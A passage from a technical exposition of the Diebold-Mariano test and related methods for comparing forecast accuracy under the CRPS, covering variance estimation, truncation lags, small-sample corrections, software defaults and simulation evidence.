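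The limit theorem holds if the differentials are strongly mixing, meaning that events j steps apart approach independence as j grows, and do so fast enough. *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* (Zhu and Timmermann, 2020) uses such a condition for a related test based on block averages. The required rate depends on the tails of the differentials. If their fourth moments are finite, the measure of dependence must fall faster than 1/j². If all their moments are finite, as they are for CRPS differentials when the area between the two forecasts has a fixed upper limit, it only needs to fall somewhat faster than 1/j.

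How quickly the autocorrelations must decay also depends on the sample size. Suppose each differential equals ρ times its predecessor plus independent noise. The long-run variance is then (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times γ_0, which is 3γ_0 for ρ = 0.5 and 39γ_0 for ρ = 0.95. With ρ = 0.95, 1,000 differentials give about as much information about the mean as 26 independent values, and 100 differentials give about as much as three.

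*Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2024) analyses what happens as ρ approaches 1. The power of the test falls at first. Once ρ is close enough to 1 relative to the sample size, the statistic has the same limiting distribution whether or not the null hypothesis is true, and the test frequently rejects when the methods are equally accurate. Coroneo and Iacone expect this problem mainly in comparisons with a naive benchmark. They compare a simple model's forecasts of euro-area inflation with a constant forecast of 2%, whose errors persist for as long as inflation stays away from 2%. At short horizons the benchmark is less accurate, but the test does not reject. It can therefore be harder to show that a good forecast beats a poor one than that it beats a nearly equal one.

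### Diebold's defence of the assumption

Diebold concedes that no economic series is ever exactly covariance stationary, but defends Assumption DM as a useful approximation. One of his arguments is that forecasters try to remove predictable patterns from their errors. An optimal forecast has stationary errors, and a forecast whose errors drift without bound is so far from optimal that its user would probably notice. This argument is persuasive when both forecasts are serious, but much less so when one is a naive benchmark, since nobody tries to remove the patterns from the errors of a benchmark that always predicts 2%.

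Another argument is that the differential can be stationary even if neither loss is. Suppose both losses contain the same wandering component x_t:

$$L_{1t}=x_t+\varepsilon_{1t},\qquad L_{2t}=x_t+\varepsilon_{2t},\qquad d_t=\varepsilon_{1t}-\varepsilon_{2t}.$$

The component x_t cancels, and d_t is stationary if ε_1t and ε_2t are. Diebold considers this plausible because forecasters share much of their information.

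The expected CRPS contains a component of this kind, the integral of H_t(1 − H_t). If the weather becomes harder to predict over the years, this component rises equally for both methods and cancels from the expected differential. The forecasts' distances from the true distribution remain in the differential, and they may grow as well. For example, if F is always correct and G always has twice the correct standard deviation, an upward trend in the correct standard deviation multiplies both expected scores by the same factor, so the gap between them also grows.

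Diebold's most important argument is that users can check the assumption. He recommends plotting the differentials, examining their autocorrelations and spectrum (how their variance divides among slow and fast fluctuations), and testing for trends, structural breaks and unit roots. A unit root is the case ρ = 1, in which shocks never fade. Coroneo and Iacone also suggest a unit root test before applying the Diebold-Mariano test. An apparent break doesn't always violate the assumption, because a series in which relative accuracy switches between two states at random, with fixed switching probabilities, can still be covariance stationary. But a short series may show only one switch, and then the user can't tell whether the change is permanent.

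### The test as a regression, and the conditional test

The statistic can also come from a regression with no explanatory variables:

$$d_t=\mu+u_t .$$

The least-squares estimate of the intercept μ is the mean differential. Its t-statistic is DM if the standard error allows for autocorrelation and changing variance and uses the same estimate of ω². As Diebold points out, the regression form makes it easy to add variables that may explain when one method does better, such as an indicator for recessions.

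Giacomini and White (2003), in the working-paper version of *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, develop this idea into a test of a stronger null hypothesis. They require the expected differential to be zero given the information available when the methods issued their forecasts:

$$E(d_t\mid\mathcal I_{t-k})=0 ,$$

where I_{t−k} is that information. Equal predictive accuracy requires only a tie on average. Under the conditional hypothesis, nothing known at the time of the forecast can predict which method will score better. Giacomini and White allow any loss function and include forecasts of whole distributions, so the CRPS fits their framework.

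The user picks a vector h_{t−k} of q variables that are known when the methods issue their forecasts, usually a constant and one or two others. Under the conditional null hypothesis, the products Z_t = h_{t−k} d_t have expected value zero. The test statistic is

$$T=n\,\bar Z'\,\hat\Omega^{-1}\bar Z ,$$

where Z̄ is the average of the products and Ω̂ estimates their long-run covariance matrix. In large samples T follows a chi-squared distribution with q degrees of freedom if the null hypothesis is true. With a constant as the only variable, T is the square of the Diebold-Mariano statistic, apart from the way the variance is estimated.

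Suppose two methods each issue 400 one-day-ahead temperature forecasts, half of them on days with a westerly wind. F scores better by 0.05 on average after westerly days and worse by 0.05 after the others, so the mean differential and DM are both zero. If the differentials have a standard deviation of 0.4 around these averages, T with a constant and a wind indicator is about 6.2. This exceeds 5.99, the 5% critical value for two degrees of freedom, so the conditional test rejects. With humidity instead of wind, it might not have rejected. Giacomini and White acknowledge that the test can miss patterns that the chosen variables do not capture, and that irrelevant variables reduce its power.

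For one-step-ahead forecasts, the conditional null hypothesis implies that the differentials are uncorrelated, so Ω̂ needs no autocovariances. Omitting them is unsafe when testing only for equal average performance. Zhu and Timmermann simulated 10,000 series of 20,000 cases in which a three-period rolling average and a constant forecast of zero had the same expected squared error. With skewed noise, the test without autocovariances rejected in 23.8% of the series at the 5% level, compared with 7.3% for the Diebold-Mariano test with a Newey-West variance estimate.

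A more basic objection is that the conditional null hypothesis is hardly ever true. Zhu and Timmermann prove that under squared error it holds only if the expected outcome is always exactly halfway between the two point forecasts. McCracken (2020), in another paper called *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, shows how odd this is with inflation forecasts from Morgan Stanley and J.P. Morgan. Expected inflation would have to equal the average of their forecasts every month. If Morgan Stanley also tied with Goldman Sachs in this sense, J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs would have to issue identical forecasts.

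The contradiction between three banks does not carry over to the CRPS, because three different distributions can be equally far from the truth, for example if one is too high, one too low and one too wide. An exact tie in every case is still implausible. Two normal forecasts with the same mean and standard deviations of 1 and 2 would tie under a normal truth with that mean only if its standard deviation were about 1.46 every time.

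A null hypothesis that is almost certainly false is still useful if the test reliably detects departures from it. In McCracken's simulations, which used squared error, the test often did not. When the forecaster's estimation window differed from the one that made the null hypothesis true, the version with only a constant generally rejected in well under 25% of samples with up to 175 cases, and in 10% to 80% of samples with 1,000 cases. McCracken also found that the version with the previous differential as an added variable rejected a true null hypothesis 16% to 19% of the time, instead of 5%, if the variance estimate ignored changes in the variance of the differentials. Those changes are likely under the CRPS too, because differentials tend to be larger in volatile periods.

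After a rejection, Giacomini and White suggest using the regression to choose between the methods. The user regresses past differentials on the chosen variables, inserts their current values, and picks G if the predicted differential is positive and F if it is negative. In the temperature example, the user picks F after westerly days and G after the others.

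## Theory: autocovariances and the choice of truncation lag

The long-run variance ω² in the denominator of the test statistic includes the autocovariances at every lag. A sample of n differentials gives estimates only up to lag n − 1, and those at long lags are very poor, since the estimate at lag n − 1 comes from a single product. The user therefore has to stop at some truncation lag m. The choice of m can change whether the test finds a significant difference between the same forecasts.

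A truncation lag of zero can distort the test when the differentials are autocorrelated. In the earlier example where each differential equals half its predecessor plus noise, ω² is 3γ_0, so using γ_0 in its place makes the standard error too small by a factor of √3. Under the null hypothesis the statistic has a standard deviation of 1.73 instead of 1, and it falls outside ±1.96 about 26% of the time instead of 5%. Negative correlation has the opposite effect. If each differential equals minus half its predecessor plus noise, ω² is a third of γ_0, and the same test almost never rejects, even when one method is moderately better. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) describes positive autocorrelation in the differentials as typical of empirical macroeconomic work.

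### The k − 1 rule

The usual starting point for m comes from the errors of ideal forecasts. Diebold and Lopez write the outcome as a weighted sum of uncorrelated shocks, one of which arrives at each time step:

$$y_t=\mu+\varepsilon_t+b_1\varepsilon_{t-1}+b_2\varepsilon_{t-2}+\cdots$$

The best linear forecast issued k steps earlier already contains every shock that had arrived by then. It misses only the last k:

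$$e_t=\varepsilon_t+b_1\varepsilon_{t-1}+\cdots+b_{k-1}\varepsilon_{t-k+1}.$$

Errors from optimal k-step-ahead forecasts made j steps apart share k − j shocks if j < k, and none otherwise. For three-step-ahead forecasts, neighbouring errors share two shocks, errors two steps apart share one, and errors three steps apart share none. Diebold and Mariano therefore suggested including only the autocovariances up to lag k − 1. For one-step-ahead forecasts, the truncation lag m is 0.

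The user has to count k in outcomes, not in days or hours. In *Confidence intervals using statistical tests*, a tutorial for the Python package scores, k is the number of outcomes that arrive between the issue of the forecast and its verification, including the verifying one. For example, afternoon rainfall in New Zealand accumulates from 00 to 06 UTC. A forecast for tomorrow issued at 09 UTC today has k = 1, but one issued at 03 UTC has k = 2 because today's total is still incomplete. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) applies the rule to forecasts at eight horizons, with a truncation lag of 0 for the four horizons shorter than a year and 1 for the rest.

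### Why CRPS differentials can stay correlated for longer

The rule concerns forecast errors, but the test uses the autocovariances of the score differentials. The rule carries over exactly in some cases, such as when F and G are both normal and centred on the same ideal forecast, with standard deviations 1 and 2, and the shocks are independent. The differential then depends only on the forecast error, so differentials k or more steps apart are independent.

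If the gap between the two forecast distributions changes over time, the differential depends on that gap as well as on the error. The gap can persist even when k = 1. In the earlier example, the outcome is A + B + noise, and one forecaster knows A while the other knows B. Suppose that A and B each have variance 1 and change slowly, with each value equal to 0.9 times the previous one plus independent noise, and that neither forecaster learns from past outcomes. Both forecasters still have an expected CRPS of 0.798, so the null hypothesis is true. But when B is far from zero, the forecaster who knows only A does badly, and B will probably stay far from zero for several steps.

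The autocorrelation of the differentials in this example is about 0.26 at lag 1, 0.21 at lag 2 and 0.17 at lag 3, and then falls by a factor of 0.81 per step. These autocorrelations are modest, but together they raise the long-run variance to 3.8γ_0. With m = 0, the value given by the k − 1 rule, the test rejects the true null hypothesis about 31% of the time in large samples. Diebold and Lopez warn that weak correlation can require a large correction because the autocovariances accumulate.

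The factor is 0.81 rather than 0.9 because the penalty for not knowing B depends on the size of B and hardly at all on its sign. Coroneo and Iacone find the same pattern under squared error when they compare a forecast that uses a persistent predictor with one that always issues the average outcome. The differential contains the square of the predictor, so if the predictor has autoregressive coefficient φ, the differential behaves like a series with coefficient φ² plus noise.

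Persistence can enter in other ways:

- A forecast may average recent outcomes. Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, a paper on an R package for these tests, use a simulation design that compares a constant forecast of zero with the mean of the last R outcomes. Two rolling means issued j steps apart share R − j outcomes, so the differentials can stay correlated up to lag R − 1, even at k = 1. Their values of R run from 25 to 175.
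- Volatility may persist. The normal forecasts with standard deviations 1 and 2 tie when the true standard deviation is about 1.46. In a calm month the narrower one does better, which gives a run of mostly negative differentials. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, point out that volatility clustering calls for additional lags.
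- A benchmark may ignore current conditions. In Coroneo and Iacone's euro-area data, the squared errors of the constant 2% inflation forecast have an autocorrelation of 0.86 at one quarter and 0.34 at four. Those of the competing model's one-quarter-ahead forecasts have −0.09 at one quarter.

Lerch and colleagues concede that the k − 1 assumption can fail in practice, but they consider it reasonable and useful. The assumption is most plausible when both methods use nearly the same information and their distributions differ by a stable amount. It is hard to accept for a comparison with a benchmark, where the gap between the forecasts varies with the weather or the business cycle.

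As Diebold advises, users can check for correlation beyond lag k − 1 by examining the sample autocorrelations. Diebold and Lopez also describe a formal test by Cumby and Huizinga, which jointly tests several autocorrelations from lag k onwards. Neither method is reliable in short samples. With 40 uncorrelated differentials, a sample autocorrelation has a standard deviation of about 0.16, so a true autocorrelation of 0.26 would often go undetected. The example above has an autocorrelation of this size, and its variance estimate is more than three times too small.

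### The rectangular and Bartlett estimators

Both common estimators start from the sample autocovariances,

$$\hat\gamma_j=\frac1n\sum_{t=j+1}^{n}(d_t-\bar d)(d_{t-j}-\bar d).$$

The rectangular estimator gives each one up to lag m full weight:

$$\hat\omega^2_{\text{rect}}=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{m}\hat\gamma_j .$$

With m = k − 1, this is the estimator that Diebold and Mariano recommended, and Lerch and colleagues give it for tests on proper scores such as the CRPS. However, the estimate can be negative, because the sample autocovariances can be large and negative. Including every lag does not solve the problem. Deviations from the sample mean add up to zero, so with m = n − 1 the estimate is exactly zero for every data set.

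The Bartlett estimator, also called Newey-West, lets the weights fall with the lag:

$$\hat\omega^2_{\text{Bart}}=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Bigl(1-\frac{j}{m+1}\Bigr)\hat\gamma_j .$$

The Bartlett estimate can't be negative, because it is a sum of squares divided by a positive number. Suppose we add m zeros to each end of the series of deviations, sum every run of m + 1 consecutive values, and square each total. Two deviations j ≤ m steps apart appear together in m + 1 − j of these runs, so dividing the sum of the squares by n(m + 1) gives the Bartlett estimate.

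However, the Bartlett estimator also shrinks true autocovariances. Suppose k = 2, γ_1 = 0.4γ_0, and all later autocovariances are zero, so that ω² = 1.8γ_0. With m = 1, the estimator halves the weight on lag 1 and gives about 1.4γ_0 in large samples, so a test at the 5% level rejects a true null hypothesis about 8% of the time. With m = 5, it gives about 1.67γ_0, and the test rejects about 6% of the time. The Bartlett estimator therefore needs a longer lag than the k − 1 rule gives. In *DMARIANO*, a support thread for the econometrics program RATS, a user with annual forecasts updated every month planned to use 10 lags with Newey-West weights. The reply recommended about 15, because the weight on lag 10 would otherwise be only about 10%.

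Lerch and colleagues also describe a variant by Diks and colleagues:

$$\hat\omega^2=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Bigl(1-\frac jJ\Bigr)\hat\gamma_j ,\qquad J=\lfloor n^{1/4}\rfloor .$$

The brackets mean rounding down. The weight is zero at j = J, so the longest lag with a nonzero weight is J − 1, and the formula is the Bartlett estimator with m = J − 1. For n = 100, J is 3, and lags 1 and 2 have weights of 2/3 and 1/3. With fewer than 16 cases, J is 1 and the estimate is γ̂_0, which does not account for autocorrelation.

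According to Lerch and colleagues, this variant tends to give larger variances and smaller test statistics than the rectangular estimator with m = k − 1, especially when n is large. The reverse can happen with long horizons and short samples. With four-step-ahead forecasts and 80 cases, the variant gives lag 1 half weight, while the rectangular estimator gives lags 1 to 3 full weight.

Software and papers differ on whether the reported number of lags includes the first lag with zero weight. Shin and Schor, for example, use weights of 1 − j/M, so their M is m + 1 in the notation used here. Two users who both report three Newey-West lags may therefore have computed different statistics.

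### A worked series

Suppose that twelve two-step-ahead forecasts give these CRPS differentials, in time order:

0.3, 0.5, 0.2, −0.1, −0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.0, −0.1, 0.2, 0.2

The mean is 0.15, which favours G. The squared deviations from the mean sum to 0.51, so γ̂_0 = 0.51/12 = 0.0425. The eleven products of neighbouring deviations sum to 0.1925, so γ̂_1 = 0.1925/12 = 0.0160. Similarly, γ̂_2 = −0.0229 and γ̂_3 = −0.0277.

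With m = 1, the rectangular estimate is 0.0425 + 2 × 0.0160 = 0.0746. The standard error is √(0.0746/12) = 0.0788, and DM = 0.15/0.0788 = 1.90.

| m | Rectangular variance | DM | Bartlett variance | DM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0425 | 2.52 | 0.0425 | 2.52 |
| 1 | 0.0746 | 1.90 | 0.0585 | 2.15 |
| 2 | 0.0288 | 3.06 | 0.0486 | 2.36 |
| 3 | −0.0267 | none | 0.0298 | 3.01 |

Only the rectangular statistic at lag k − 1 does not reject at the normal critical value of 1.96. The differentials rise and fall in waves of about five steps, so the autocovariances at lags 2 and 3 are negative and including them reduces the estimated variance. A longer lag is therefore not always more cautious. The sample autocorrelations at lags 1 to 3 are 0.38, −0.54 and −0.65. With twelve uncorrelated values, each would have a standard deviation of nearly 0.3, so this series provides little reliable information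 about its long-run variance.

If the same differentials came from four-step-ahead forecasts, the k − 1 rule would give m = 3 and a negative variance estimate, so the test statistic wouldn't exist. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse found that such estimates are common in small samples at long horizons, and they compare several ways to proceed. Diebold and Mariano suggest treating the variance as zero and rejecting. A user can instead never reject in this situation, drop the autocovariances and compute an ordinary t-statistic, which is 2.41 here, or switch to the Bartlett estimator, which gives 3.01. For this series, three of the four treatments reject.

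### Automatic lag rules

The normal limit for the Bartlett version requires m to grow with n, but more slowly than n. A larger m captures more of the true autocovariance but makes the estimate noisier. When m is small relative to n, the standard deviation of the Bartlett estimate is roughly √(4(m + 1)/(3n)) times ω². For n = 400, this is 14% of ω² with m = 5 and 29% with m = 25.

Many rules set m from the sample size alone. For several of these rules, the table gives the largest lag with a positive weight. The last column applies each rule to the one-step-ahead example with A and B, where the true long-run variance is 3.8γ_0. These calculations use the critical value 1.96 and include only the error from omitting or shrinking autocovariances.

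| Rule for m | n = 40 | n = 100 | n = 400 | Rejections of the true null, n = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k − 1, with k = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 31% |
| ⌊n^(1/4)⌋ − 1 (Diks and colleagues) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 19% |
| ⌈0.75 n^(1/3)⌉ − 1 (a textbook rule) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 15% |
| ⌈4(n/100)^(2/9)⌉ − 1 (Newey and West) | 3 | 3 | 5 | 15% |
| ⌈n^(1/3)⌉ | 4 | 5 | 8 | 12% |
| ⌊√n⌋ − 1 (Coroneo and Iacone) | 5 | 9 | 19 | 8% |
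| ⌈1.3√n⌉ − 1 (Lazarus and colleagues) | 8 | 12 | 25 | 7% |

The short rules leave out much of the correlation. The long rules look good in this column only because it ignores the noise in the variance estimate, which raises the actual rates. Lazarus and colleagues intended their rule for fixed-smoothing tests, whose wider critical values allow for that noise, so it should not be used with the normal critical value of 1.96.

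None of these rules uses the forecast horizon. With seven-step-ahead forecasts and 100 cases, the Newey-West rule gives m = 3, although the overlap alone produces correlation up to lag 6. Taking the larger of k − 1 and the rule's value avoids this. Other procedures estimate the persistence of the differentials and use a longer lag when it is higher. Coroneo and Iacone expect these procedures to prevent the worst errors under strong persistence but not to solve the problem.

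### The Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold correction

In small samples the rectangular estimator is too low on average, even when m is right. The deviations come from the sample mean, which lies closer to the data than the true mean does, and this biases every sample autocovariance downwards. The size of the bias is easy to work out for uncorrelated differentials. The expected value of γ̂_0 is then γ_0(1 − 1/n), and that of γ̂_j is −γ_0(n − j)/n². Adding γ̂_0 and twice the terms up to lag k − 1 gives

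$$E(\hat\omega^2_{\text{rect}})=\gamma_0\,\frac{n+1-2k+k(k-1)/n}{n}.$$

Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed dividing the estimated variance by this fraction, which multiplies the statistic by its square root:

$$\mathrm{DM}^*=\mathrm{DM}\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2k+k(k-1)/n}{n}} .$$

Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997) multiply the DM statistic by a small-sample correction factor and compare the result with the critical value of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom instead of the normal one. For forecast horizon k = 1, the corrected statistic is the ordinary t-statistic. For correlated differentials, the correction is approximate. The multiplier is 0.995 for 100 one-step-ahead forecasts, 0.935 for 100 seven-step-ahead forecasts and 0.81 for 40 eight-step-ahead forecasts.

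In the worked series, n = 12 and k = 2, so the fraction is (13 − 4 + 0.167)/12 = 0.764 and the multiplier is 0.874. The statistic falls from 1.90 to 1.66. The 5% critical value with 11 degrees of freedom is 2.20 and the p-value is about 0.12, so the test does not reject.

The correction does not fix a wrong truncation lag or a negative variance estimate. Harvey and colleagues (2017) note that it also does not fit the Bartlett estimator. The bias of that estimator depends on m and the weights, and the correction formula includes neither. With 100 uncorrelated differentials and m = 5, for example, the Bartlett estimate is about 6% too low on average, but the correction for k = 1 allows for only 1%.

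### Defaults in current software

Packages that offer a "Diebold-Mariano test" have different defaults. According to R Documentation's *Diebold-Mariano test for predictive accuracy*, the widely used `forecast` package always applies the Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold correction and uses the rectangular estimator unless the user selects Bartlett. By default, the Python library statsmodels uses Newey-West weights with m equal to the larger of k − 1 and ⌈n^(1/3)⌉, and does not apply the correction. Estima's *DMARIANO Procedure* for RATS uses the rectangular estimator by default, lets the user set the number of lags and makes the correction optional. Shin and Schor's package has a separate function for each version of the test.

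The table applies the documented formulas to the worked series, with two-sided p-values.

| Software and settings | m | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| `forecast`, horizon set to 2 | 1 | 1.66 | 0.12 |
| `forecast`, horizon left at its default of 1 | 0 | 2.41 | 0.03 |
| RATS, one lag | 1 | 1.90 | 0.06 |
| `ForeComp`, Bartlett function with default lag | 2 | 2.36 | 0.02 |
| statsmodels, horizon set to 2 | 3 | 3.01 | 0.003 |

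The most dangerous default is the horizon of 1, which `forecast`, statsmodels and other packages share. They give no warning if the forecasts were made two steps ahead. In this series, leaving the horizon at 1 is enough to turn an insignificant result into a significant one, though it makes no difference in statsmodels, where the lag is 3 either way. Switching on the correction in statsmodels lowers the statistic to 2.63, and the test still rejects.

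`ForeComp` and `scores` accept CRPS differentials directly. *Diebold-Mariano-Test* (Jobst, 2024) documents a function in the R package `eppverification` that takes two vectors of scores and computes p-values from the normal distribution. If a score is missing, the function drops that case with a warning and treats the observations on either side as consecutive. The `forecast` package expects forecast errors and raises their absolute values to a power. Users can supply the two CRPS series as errors and set the power to 1, which leaves them unchanged because the CRPS is never negative. In `statsmodels`, users can supply the scores as forecasts, with a loss function that returns them unchanged.

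When the rectangular variance is not positive, the scores package returns a missing value. It also offers a method by Hering and Genton, which fits an exponentially declining curve to the autocovariances and so guarantees a positive variance. This curve suits differentials whose correlation fades steadily, but it would fit the worked series badly because the autocovariances there change sign.

### Fixing the lag before seeing the result

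The statistics for the worked series range from 1.90 to 3.06 depending on the truncation lag m, so a user who tried every lag could choose which verdict to report. Trying several lags and keeping a significant result inflates the size of the test, even if the user does not intend to mislead. This procedure rejects whenever any of the lags rejects, so its false rejection rate is at least as high as that of the worst single lag, and usually higher.

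Users should choose the estimator, the rule for m, the correction and the critical value before computing the statistic. The rule can depend on the data through the autocorrelations, as long as the user doesn't revise it after seeing the p-value. Shin and Schor reproduce Stark's evaluation of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which works this way and sets the Bartlett lag parameter to the horizon plus four in every comparison.

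Showing the result for a range of lags is still useful, provided the result at the chosen lag remains the main one. Shin and Schor's package plots whether a fixed-smoothing test rejects at each lag, next to estimates of the size distortion and the loss of power. They use it to compare the squared errors of the survey's forecasts with those of a no-change forecast, in two samples of 40 quarters. For current-quarter output growth from 2007 to 2016, the test rejects for m = 0, 1 and 2 but not at any longer lag in the plot. For unemployment four quarters ahead from 1987 to 1996, it rejects at every lag. Only the result for output growth therefore depends on the choice of lag.

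## Simulations: how often the test rejects when the forecasts are equally accurate

The normal critical values of the Diebold-Mariano test are derived for large samples, but many comparisons of economic forecasts have only 20 to 40 cases. Simulations can measure how often the test wrongly rejects equal accuracy in such samples. Most simulation studies use squared error rather than the CRPS, but their results should still be a fair guide for CRPS differentials with similar autocorrelations, because the test uses only the series of differentials.

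### Negative variance estimates

Harvey and colleagues (2017) simulated squared-error differentials for horizons of one to six steps and samples of 8, 16, 32 and 64 forecasts. Each method's k-step-ahead errors were moving averages of normal shocks, so errors fewer than k steps apart could be correlated. Both methods had the same error variance and therefore the same expected loss. The researchers generated 10,000 series for each setting and tested at the 10% level, using the rectangular estimator with m = k − 1 and the Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold correction.

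The table shows the share of series with a negative variance estimate when the errors were uncorrelated, though a user of the test would not know that they were.

| Horizon k | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 32 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 27.5% | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 42.2% | 21.7% | 8.5% | 1.7% |

With n = 8 and k = 6, the estimator adds up five sample autocovariances, and the one at lag 5 comes from only three products. Negative estimates are less common when the errors are strongly correlated, because the true autocovariances are then positive. With moving-average weights taken from US inflation forecasts, the shares in the last row fall to 36.7%, 12.1%, 2.4% and 0.1%.

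Diebold and Mariano expected negative estimates of the long-run variance to be rare, and a 1999 simulation study by the economist Todd Clark found them in fewer than 3% of series. Both considered forecasts at most two steps ahead. Harvey and colleagues list four published studies that applied the test to fewer than 25 forecasts at horizons of six steps or more. In their simulation, modelled on a study of euro-area inflation, negative estimates were rare with 29 forecasts four quarters ahead, but occurred in about 15% of series with 25 forecasts eight quarters ahead and in about a third with 21 forecasts twelve quarters ahead.

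Diebold and Mariano suggest treating a negative variance estimate as zero and rejecting, which adds the whole share of series with negative estimates to the size of the test. For eight six-step-ahead forecasts with uncorrelated errors, the test rejected in 46.9% of the series instead of 10%. The estimate was negative in 42.2% of the series, and it was positive with a large test statistic in the other 4.7%.

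The form of the differential hardly affects how often the estimate is negative. Harvey and colleagues repeated the exercise with the differential e₁(e₁ − e₂), where e₁ and e₂ are the two forecast errors. This differential is used to test whether combining the second forecast with the first would reduce the squared error. At k = 6, 42.4% of the estimates were negative with eight forecasts and 22.0% with 16, almost the same as before. CRPS differentials with similar autocorrelations should therefore produce negative estimates about as often.

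### Fixed-smoothing tests

A positive variance estimate can also be far too small, which makes the statistic too large with no visible sign of a problem. Using the critical value of 1.96 treats the estimate as if it were the true long-run variance. Student's t distribution allows for error in the estimated variance when observations are independent, and fixed-smoothing tests do the same when they are correlated.

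Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, apply two such tests to forecast comparisons. One of them estimates the long-run variance from the periodogram, which measures how strongly a series moves in waves of different lengths. For a wave that completes j full cycles within the sample, calculate

$$P_j=\frac1n\left[\Bigl(\sum_{t=1}^{n}d_t\cos\frac{2\pi jt}{n}\Bigr)^2+\Bigl(\sum_{t=1}^{n}d_t\sin\frac{2\pi jt}{n}\Bigr)^2\right].$$

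This is the periodogram value at j cycles, apart from a constant factor. The variance estimate is the average of the first B values,

$$\hat\omega^2=\frac1B\sum_{j=1}^{B}P_j .$$

The variance estimate can't be negative, because every term is a sum of squares. If the differentials are uncorrelated, each P_j has expected value γ_0. Positive autocorrelation raises this expected value most for slow waves (small j), where it is close to the long-run variance.

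In large samples, the cosine and sine sums behave like normal variables with the same variance, independent of each other and of the mean differential. Each P_j therefore contributes two independent squares, and under the null hypothesis the ratio of the mean to its estimated standard error follows Student's t distribution with 2B degrees of freedom. Because B stays fixed as n grows, the estimated standard error remains noisy, and the t distribution accounts for this noise.

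The twelve differentials from earlier, which have a mean of 0.15, illustrate the calculation. Coroneo and Iacone recommend setting B to the cube root of n, rounded down, which is 2 here. The two periodogram values are P₁ = 0.019 and P₂ = 0.183, and the second is much larger because the series rises and falls about twice in twelve steps. Their average is 0.101, so the standard error is √(0.101/12) = 0.092 and the statistic is 1.64. With four degrees of freedom, the 5% critical value is 2.78 and the p-value is about 0.18, so the test does not reject equal accuracy.

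The other fixed-smoothing test keeps the Bartlett estimator and changes only the critical value. The econometricians Nicholas Kiefer and Timothy Vogelsang derived the distribution of the statistic for a truncation lag that is a fixed share of the sample. With b = (m + 1)/n, the two-sided 5% critical value is approximately

$$1.96+2.9694\,b+0.4160\,b^2-0.5324\,b^3 .$$

In the same twelve-case example, the Bartlett statistic with m = 2 was 2.36, which exceeds 1.96. But the critical value for b = 0.25 is 2.72, so this test does not reject either.

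Coroneo and Iacone recommend m + 1 = √n for the Bartlett version, rounded down. Under their two rules, the 5% critical values are:

| n | Bartlett: m | Critical value | Periodogram: B | Critical value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 2.41 | 3 | 2.45 |
| 100 | 9 | 2.26 | 4 | 2.31 |
| 400 | 19 | 2.11 | 7 | 2.14 |

When the differentials are correlated, a smaller B or a larger m keeps the size closer to its nominal level, because the estimate relies on lower frequencies. It also reduces power and raises the critical value, which is 4.30 at the 5% level with B = 1.

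### How the remedies compare

Harvey and colleagues compared the periodogram test with several simpler ways of handling a negative variance estimate. The table shows how often each method rejects at k = 6 under strong correlation, where the correct rate is 10%.

| Treatment | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 32 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If negative, reject | 45.2% | 27.7% | 18.7% | 13.6% |
| If negative, do not reject | 8.5% | 15.6% | 16.3% | 13.5% |
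| If negative, use γ̂₀ alone | 24.0% | 20.8% | 17.2% | 13.5% |
| If negative, use Bartlett with m = k − 1 | 31.1% | 21.8% | 17.3% | 13.5% |
| Always use Bartlett with m = k − 1 | 47.4% | 31.2% | 23.6% | 18.8% |
| Periodogram, B = n^(1/3) rounded down | 24.1% | 11.8% | 10.7% | 10.0% |
| Periodogram, B = n^(1/4) rounded down | 9.8% | 11.8% | 8.9% | 8.8% |

Never rejecting when the variance estimate is negative seems to work with eight forecasts only because two errors offset each other. The test could not reject in the 36.7% of series with a negative estimate, and it rejected too often in the others, about 13% of the time. With 16 or 32 forecasts, negative estimates are less common, so they offset less of the excess rejection. Always using the Bartlett estimator does worst at n = 8 because its lag is too short for its declining weights and its critical values ignore the noise in the variance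 estimate.

The size of the periodogram test was close to 10% except with eight forecasts and B = 2, and it stayed below 12% in every setting with more than eight forecasts. To separate the effect of the new variance estimate from that of the new critical values, Harvey and colleagues compared the periodogram statistic with the usual t critical values, with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Where the Bartlett test was worst, this removed roughly half of its excess rejections, so both changes matter. Errors with heavier tails than the normal distribution gave similar results. Shortening the rectangular lag until the estimate turned positive did not do better, and neither did the exponential curve of Hering and Genton that the scores package offers.

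For one-step-ahead forecasts, the simulated differentials were uncorrelated and all the tests had nearly the right size, so the periodogram test lost power without a useful improvement in size. Harvey and colleagues compared power after adjusting every test to a size of exactly 10%. With eight forecasts and one method's error variance twelve times the other's, the ordinary corrected test rejected in 71% of the series, compared with 56% for the periodogram test with B = 2 and 36% with B = 1. With 64 forecasts and a variance ratio of 2, the ordinary corrected test rejected in 70%, compared with 64% for the periodogram test with B = 4 and 56% with B = 2. At longer horizons, the periodogram test was usually at least as powerful as the alternatives with tolerable size. Harvey and colleagues therefore recommend the ordinary corrected test for k = 1 and the periodogram test for longer horizons.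 They prefer the cube-root rule for B, except for very short samples at long horizons.

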